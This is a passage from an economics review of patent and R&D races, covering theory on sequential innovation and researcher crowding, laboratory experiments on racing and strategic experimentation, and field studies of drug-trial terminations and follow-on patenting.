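
A patent holder could in principle get the same benefit by licensing its rival. But Bessen and Maskin argue that the holder often doesn't know how much the rival expects to earn, so it may set a fee that only a rival with low research costs would accept. A rival with higher costs would do no research, even if its work would have been worthwhile. Bessen and Maskin find that patents raise welfare on average in their model with a single innovation, but lower it in the sequential version.

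Their result requires that imitators need time or specialised skills to enter, so that the inventor still earns something. If anybody could copy a product immediately and for free, revenue would fall to zero and nobody would pay for the first step. It also helps that the same firm can profit from later steps, because an inventor who leaves the field after one discovery gains nothing from a faster sequence.

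### Too many researchers on the best problems

When a race ends, its researchers move on to other problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani study how a fixed number of researchers divide among the problems still open. They find that too many work on the most rewarding ones, even if every winner receives the full social value of the discovery.

Suppose two researchers each choose between a problem worth 15 and one worth 10. A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 0.5, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 0.75. If both choose the better problem, each expects half of 0.75 × 15, or about 5.6. A researcher who switched to the other problem would expect only 5, so both stay. Their work then has a total expected value of 11.25, compared with 12.5 if they worked on different problems.

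The second researcher adds only 3.75 to the expected value of the better problem. The other 1.9 of that researcher's expected reward comes from reducing the colleague's chance of winning. Both researchers choose the better problem whenever it is worth more than 13.3, but this is worthwhile for society only when the problem is worth more than 20.

Repeated races add two further distortions. When someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it bears the cost of switching to a new one. The winner ignores this cost, which is largest in the most crowded fields. Researchers also have no reason to save a good problem for later. They enter fields until all active ones are equally attractive, so they expect their next problem to be worth the same whichever ones are still open. A planner would work more slowly on the best problems, because a problem keeps its value until it is solved.

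Patents don't correct this, since they give rights to solutions and not to open problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less popular fields, possibly with a levy on patent profits. The error can reverse when valuable problems are also harder. They cite a 2020 paper by Lee in which a more valuable but more difficult innovation may attract too few researchers.

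## What experiments and field studies find

The models predict effort from quantities that outsiders can rarely observe in a company, such as how feasible its researchers think a project is. In a laboratory experiment, economists set these quantities themselves, including the prize, the costs and the odds, and pay participants according to their results. Field studies cover real projects and far larger sums, but economists have to infer firms' beliefs from their actions.

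### Leaders, followers and level players

In Harris and Vickers's theory, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested this in a multistage race and found only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and the race did not become something like a monopoly as the gap widened. Level players did invest more near the end, as the theory predicts. But participants in general invested more as they made progress, a pattern Zizzo could not explain, so the theory may not be the reason level players invested more.

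Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a closer match in a race without random progress. Their 94 participants ran 470 races in pairs. The first to collect 16 points of knowledge won five Canadian dollars, and tied players split the prize. In each round, a player could buy two points for 20 cents, one point for 5 cents, or none. If both invested, each received an extra point from the other's work.

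The equilibrium of this race depends only on the gap between the players. Tied players each buy two points a round. If the gap is two points or more, the follower gives up, and the leader buys one point a round until the end.

Average effort followed the predicted order. In the longer races, level players bought 1.65 points a round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. Players who started with a lead won about 95% of the time. But many followers who should have given up kept going, and many leaders responded with full effort:

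| Gap | Followers buying two points | Followers buying none | Leaders buying two points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| 3 points | 47% | 33% | 44% |
| 4 points | 31% | 53% | 51% |
| Equilibrium at all these gaps | 0% | 100% | 0% |

This rivalry cost the players money. Two level players would have $4.20 left between them after costs if one did all the work slowly, but $2.60 if both worked at full effort throughout, a loss of 38%. Actual pairs lost less in the longer races, 27%, because one player often pulled ahead and the competition eased. When one player started two points ahead, theory predicts no loss, but pairs still lost 20%. Players came closer to equilibrium with practice.

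The distance to the finish should not affect effort in this race. Participants did buy more points per round in short races than in long ones, 1.34 against 1.19. However, the difference came almost entirely from sessions that began with the short races, so it may reflect learning or fatigue.

Kassab and Xie also find that players invest more after a round in which both received the extra point, and conclude that learning from a rival encourages investment. But players receive the extra point exactly when both have invested, so the same pattern would appear if players who were already inclined to invest kept investing.

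Experiments have also covered races in which new prizes keep coming. In theory, a small change in such a race can decide whether firms keep competing or one of them takes a lasting lead. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, found that people respond much less to these changes than theory predicts, and that most races in the experiment moved towards a lasting leader. According to the 2008 version of the paper, investment was highest when rivals were close. A quantal response model, in which people usually but not always choose the better option, explains the results better than exact Markov perfect equilibrium.

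Such mistakes may be one reason the followers in Kassab and Xie's study kept trying, since they had some chance of catching up if leaders sometimes slackened. The followers might also have misjudged their chances or enjoyed the contest, and data on effort alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Kassab and Xie also review earlier experiments. In a 2018 study by Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz, fiercer product-market competition led level firms to do more R&D and lagging firms to do less, as the step-by-step model of repeated innovation predicts. Silipo (2005) let rivals choose whether to cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they neared the finish.

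### Exploring alone and in groups

When feasibility is uncertain and the cost of effort is linear, theory predicts full effort until belief in feasibility falls to a cutoff, and none after that. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, tested this with people working alone, who chose between a safe option and a risky one that might never pay. Participants changed their exploration in the predicted direction when the prior belief, the safe income or the discount factor changed, but they reacted too weakly to the prior belief and the safe income. They also typically explored less than predicted.

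In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested whether people who learn from each other free-ride, as Keller and colleagues predict. Their 100 participants played in groups of two or three and could switch at any time between a safe option, which paid 10 a second, and a risky one, which was equally likely to be good or bad. A good risky option paid 2,500 at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one never paid. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which took the place of discounting. A lone player should explore until their belief that the risky option is good falls to 0.23, which takes about two minutes without a success.

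In half of the groups, the risky option had the same quality for everyone, so players could learn from each other's results. In the other half, its quality was independent for each player, so players could see a partner's results but learn nothing about their own option from them. Both halves played games with the same simulated random draws.

| Before a success | Pairs, same quality | Pairs, independent quality | Trios, same quality | Trios, independent quality |
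| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time exploring | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Share of time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Players who used a single cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Switches per player | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Average exploration fits the theory well. For pairs in the games participants played, theory predicts about 60% when quality is the same and 82% when it is independent. But the average can't show which equilibrium people played, because taking turns and threatening to stop lead to nearly the same total exploration.

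In the best equilibrium with threats, all players explore until the lone player's cutoff and then stop together. If players had followed it, those who could learn from each other would have used single cutoffs as often as those who could not. But they often switched back and forth, and one player frequently explored while the rest watched, as in the equilibria with turn-taking.

The experiment did not allow partial effort, so players who wanted to work at half speed had to switch back and forth. That alone would not explain why exactly one of the two players was exploring 63% of the time. If each had explored 59% of the time independently, exactly one would have been exploring only about 48% of the time.

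Hoelzemann and Klein find that their players come closer to Markov perfect equilibrium than to the equilibrium with threats, although the Markov equilibrium requires more complicated coordination. Pairs fit this prediction better than trios. They contrast this with experiments by Vespa and Wilson, in which people turned to Markov strategies when the more profitable alternatives became harder to coordinate.

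It is harder to tell whether players were free-riding or had lost hope. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate players' beliefs with Bayes' rule rather than asking for them, so a player who overreacted to a partner's failures would look like a free-rider. In the range of beliefs where players gain from free-riding, pairs who could learn from each other explored 27 percentage points less than other pairs. But they already explored 22 points less at higher beliefs, where exploring is best whatever the partner does. Players may have meant to free-ride and started too early. The additional drop in the free-riding range is statistically significant for pairs but not for trios.

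Eye-tracking rules out another explanation, that players ignored each other. In pairs who could learn from each other, 39% of players' glances at results were at their partner's, compared with about 14% in other pairs. Players who could learn from each other also earned more, by 20% in pairs and 45% in trios, though the difference for pairs was only marginally significant.

As time passed without success, the share of players exploring fell gradually, whereas theory predicts a sudden stop. Most players whose partners' results were useless used a single cutoff, so much of the gradual decline in that group came from people stopping at different times. A researcher who saw only firms' average effort could mistake this pattern for each firm slowly cutting back.

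Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), in *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, also found that people anticipate and exploit others' information. In their game, which they had already described in *Be My Guinea Pig*, two players with different safe incomes chose twice between a safe and a risky option. The player with less to lose should have been the first to try the risky option. Participants tended to explore too little, which Boyce and colleagues attribute partly to decision error. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that participants were not told the odds that the risky option was good, so their behaviour may also reflect their own guesses about those odds or a dislike of not knowing them.

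Experiments disagree about whether groups search longer than individuals. Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, as theory predicts for games in which one success settles the question. At beliefs below the lone player's cutoff, people explored less when they could learn from partners than when they could not. People in both conditions still explored much of the time at these beliefs, though theory predicts no exploration. Selection partly explains this, since beliefs fall that low only if people keep exploring. By contrast, Brütt (2025) reports in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* that groups in a 2020 experiment by Kwon continued at more pessimistic beliefs than theory predicts and produced more information than individuals.

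### Partners who can see each other's effort

Brütt's experiment tests Bonatti and Hörner's prediction that partners work less when they can see each other's effort. In it, 384 students played 30 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Each pair had two stages to achieve a breakthrough that paid each partner 13 euros. Their project was equally likely to be good or hopeless. If it was good, the chance of success in a stage was the average of their efforts, which could each range from 0 to 100%. Full effort cost a player 2 euros per stage, and half effort cost 50 cents.

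Both partners would do best to work at full effort in the first stage, because a failure would then prove the project hopeless. In equilibrium, each chooses 34% effort if effort is hidden and 10% if it is visible, because seeing hard work fail discourages the other partner.

The participants did the opposite and worked harder when effort was visible. Brütt asked them for their beliefs to find out why. They became more pessimistic after seeing a partner work hard without success, though less than Bayes' rule requires, and they expected their partners to react in the same way. They therefore knew that working hard without success could discourage a partner, but they did not reduce their effort to avoid this.

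Other pairs worked on two separate projects, where participants could learn nothing about their own chances from a partner's failure. Making effort visible raised it by a similar amount in these pairs, so the increase does not depend on learning from a partner's failures. Participants also worked harder on joint projects than on separate ones, again contrary to the prediction.

Simple reciprocity does not seem to be the reason, since a partner's first-stage effort affected second-stage effort only by changing beliefs. Brütt concludes that people lead by example and create a norm of working hard. Effort also varied less between participants when it was visible, which fits this explanation. It is hard to tell from the experiment whether people were following a norm or trying to signal optimism, because both lead people to work hard where others can see it.

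The finding that people react too weakly to failure also makes it less likely that Hoelzemann and Klein's players stopped early because they were too pessimistic, though the two games are quite different.

### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

When a rival's drug fails, a company developing a similar one loses a competitor but has more reason to doubt the approach, as in Klein and colleagues' model. Krieger (2021) separates the two effects in *Trials and Terminations* by sorting rivals according to whether they target the same disease, use the same technology, or both.

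Suppose that a technology is equally likely to be sound or useless, and that a drug based on a sound technology succeeds with probability 0.6. Success is worth 160 million dollars to a company alone in its market and 100 million to each of two. Finishing the trial costs another 30 million. The expected value of success, before this cost, changes as follows when a rival aiming at the same disease fails:

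| Rival's technology | Before the failure | After the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 37 million | 27 million |
| Different | 43 million | 48 million |

The company should abandon its drug only if the rival used the same technology.

Krieger examines drug projects from 1997 to 2014 that were in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compares how often companies abandoned projects with and without news of a rival's failure, allowing for the usual life cycle of a project.

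When a rival's project with the same technology failed, companies became 23% more likely to abandon their own at any given time. The abandonment rate more than doubled if the rival was targeting the same disease and rose by 18% if it was targeting a different one. Losing a competitor in the same market also gives a company a reason to continue, so the larger increase in abandonment there means that failures in the same disease carry much more information. When the rival used a different technology for the same disease, its failure had no effect on average and made companies more likely to continue only when few competitors were left.

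The results support models in which firms share a belief about feasibility and a failure at one firm makes all of them more pessimistic. They also show that losing a competitor affected firms less than the bad news did. Firms reacted less once a project had reached the final stage of trials, when they already knew more about their own drug.

Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from rivals' failures, they would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trial activity, at a cost of more than two billion dollars. Companies with more rivals using the same technology also appeared more willing to test risky drugs. In the basic race, an extra rival always makes a place in the race less valuable, but a rival that may give early warning of a dead end can make it more valuable.

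Two companies may drop similar drugs at about the same time because each has had bad results of its own. Krieger checks for this by looking at projects that were less likely to fail for their own reasons, and finds that it does not explain the results. The data still can't show whether managers lost confidence or investors became less willing to fund the projects. They also record when companies quit, but not how hard they worked beforehand. Because the study looks at news of failures, a company's response to a rival's success, such as Johnson & Johnson's withdrawal from the RSV race, requires separate evidence.

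### Winners and followers outside the laboratory

The laboratory races give only weak evidence about whether followers work harder than leaders, as they can when knowledge accumulates. In Kassab and Xie's race, a stock of knowledge brings a player closer to the finish but gives it no chance of winning immediately, and that chance is what lets followers catch up in Doraszelski's model. Doraszelski cites four field studies, including Josh Lerner's 1997 study of the disk-drive industry, as evidence that firms that are behind sometimes try to catch up. More than one model could explain why such a firm speeds up. It may be drawing on the knowledge effect, or it may have learned from the leader's success that the project is feasible, as in Choi's model.

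Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, study what happens after a patent race. They develop a method for identifying these races and find that they are common, particularly in information technology. To measure the effect of winning, they use a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a dividing line, here narrow winners and narrow losers. The two groups should be otherwise similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the win.

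Winners did more follow-on innovation than losers, and their later research stayed closer to the subject of the patent. Models of multistage races usually predict this for leaders, but losers may also do less because the patent shuts them out, even if they would otherwise have tried to catch up. The gap also does not show whether winners sped up or losers slowed down, and either is possible in Grossman and Shapiro's model.
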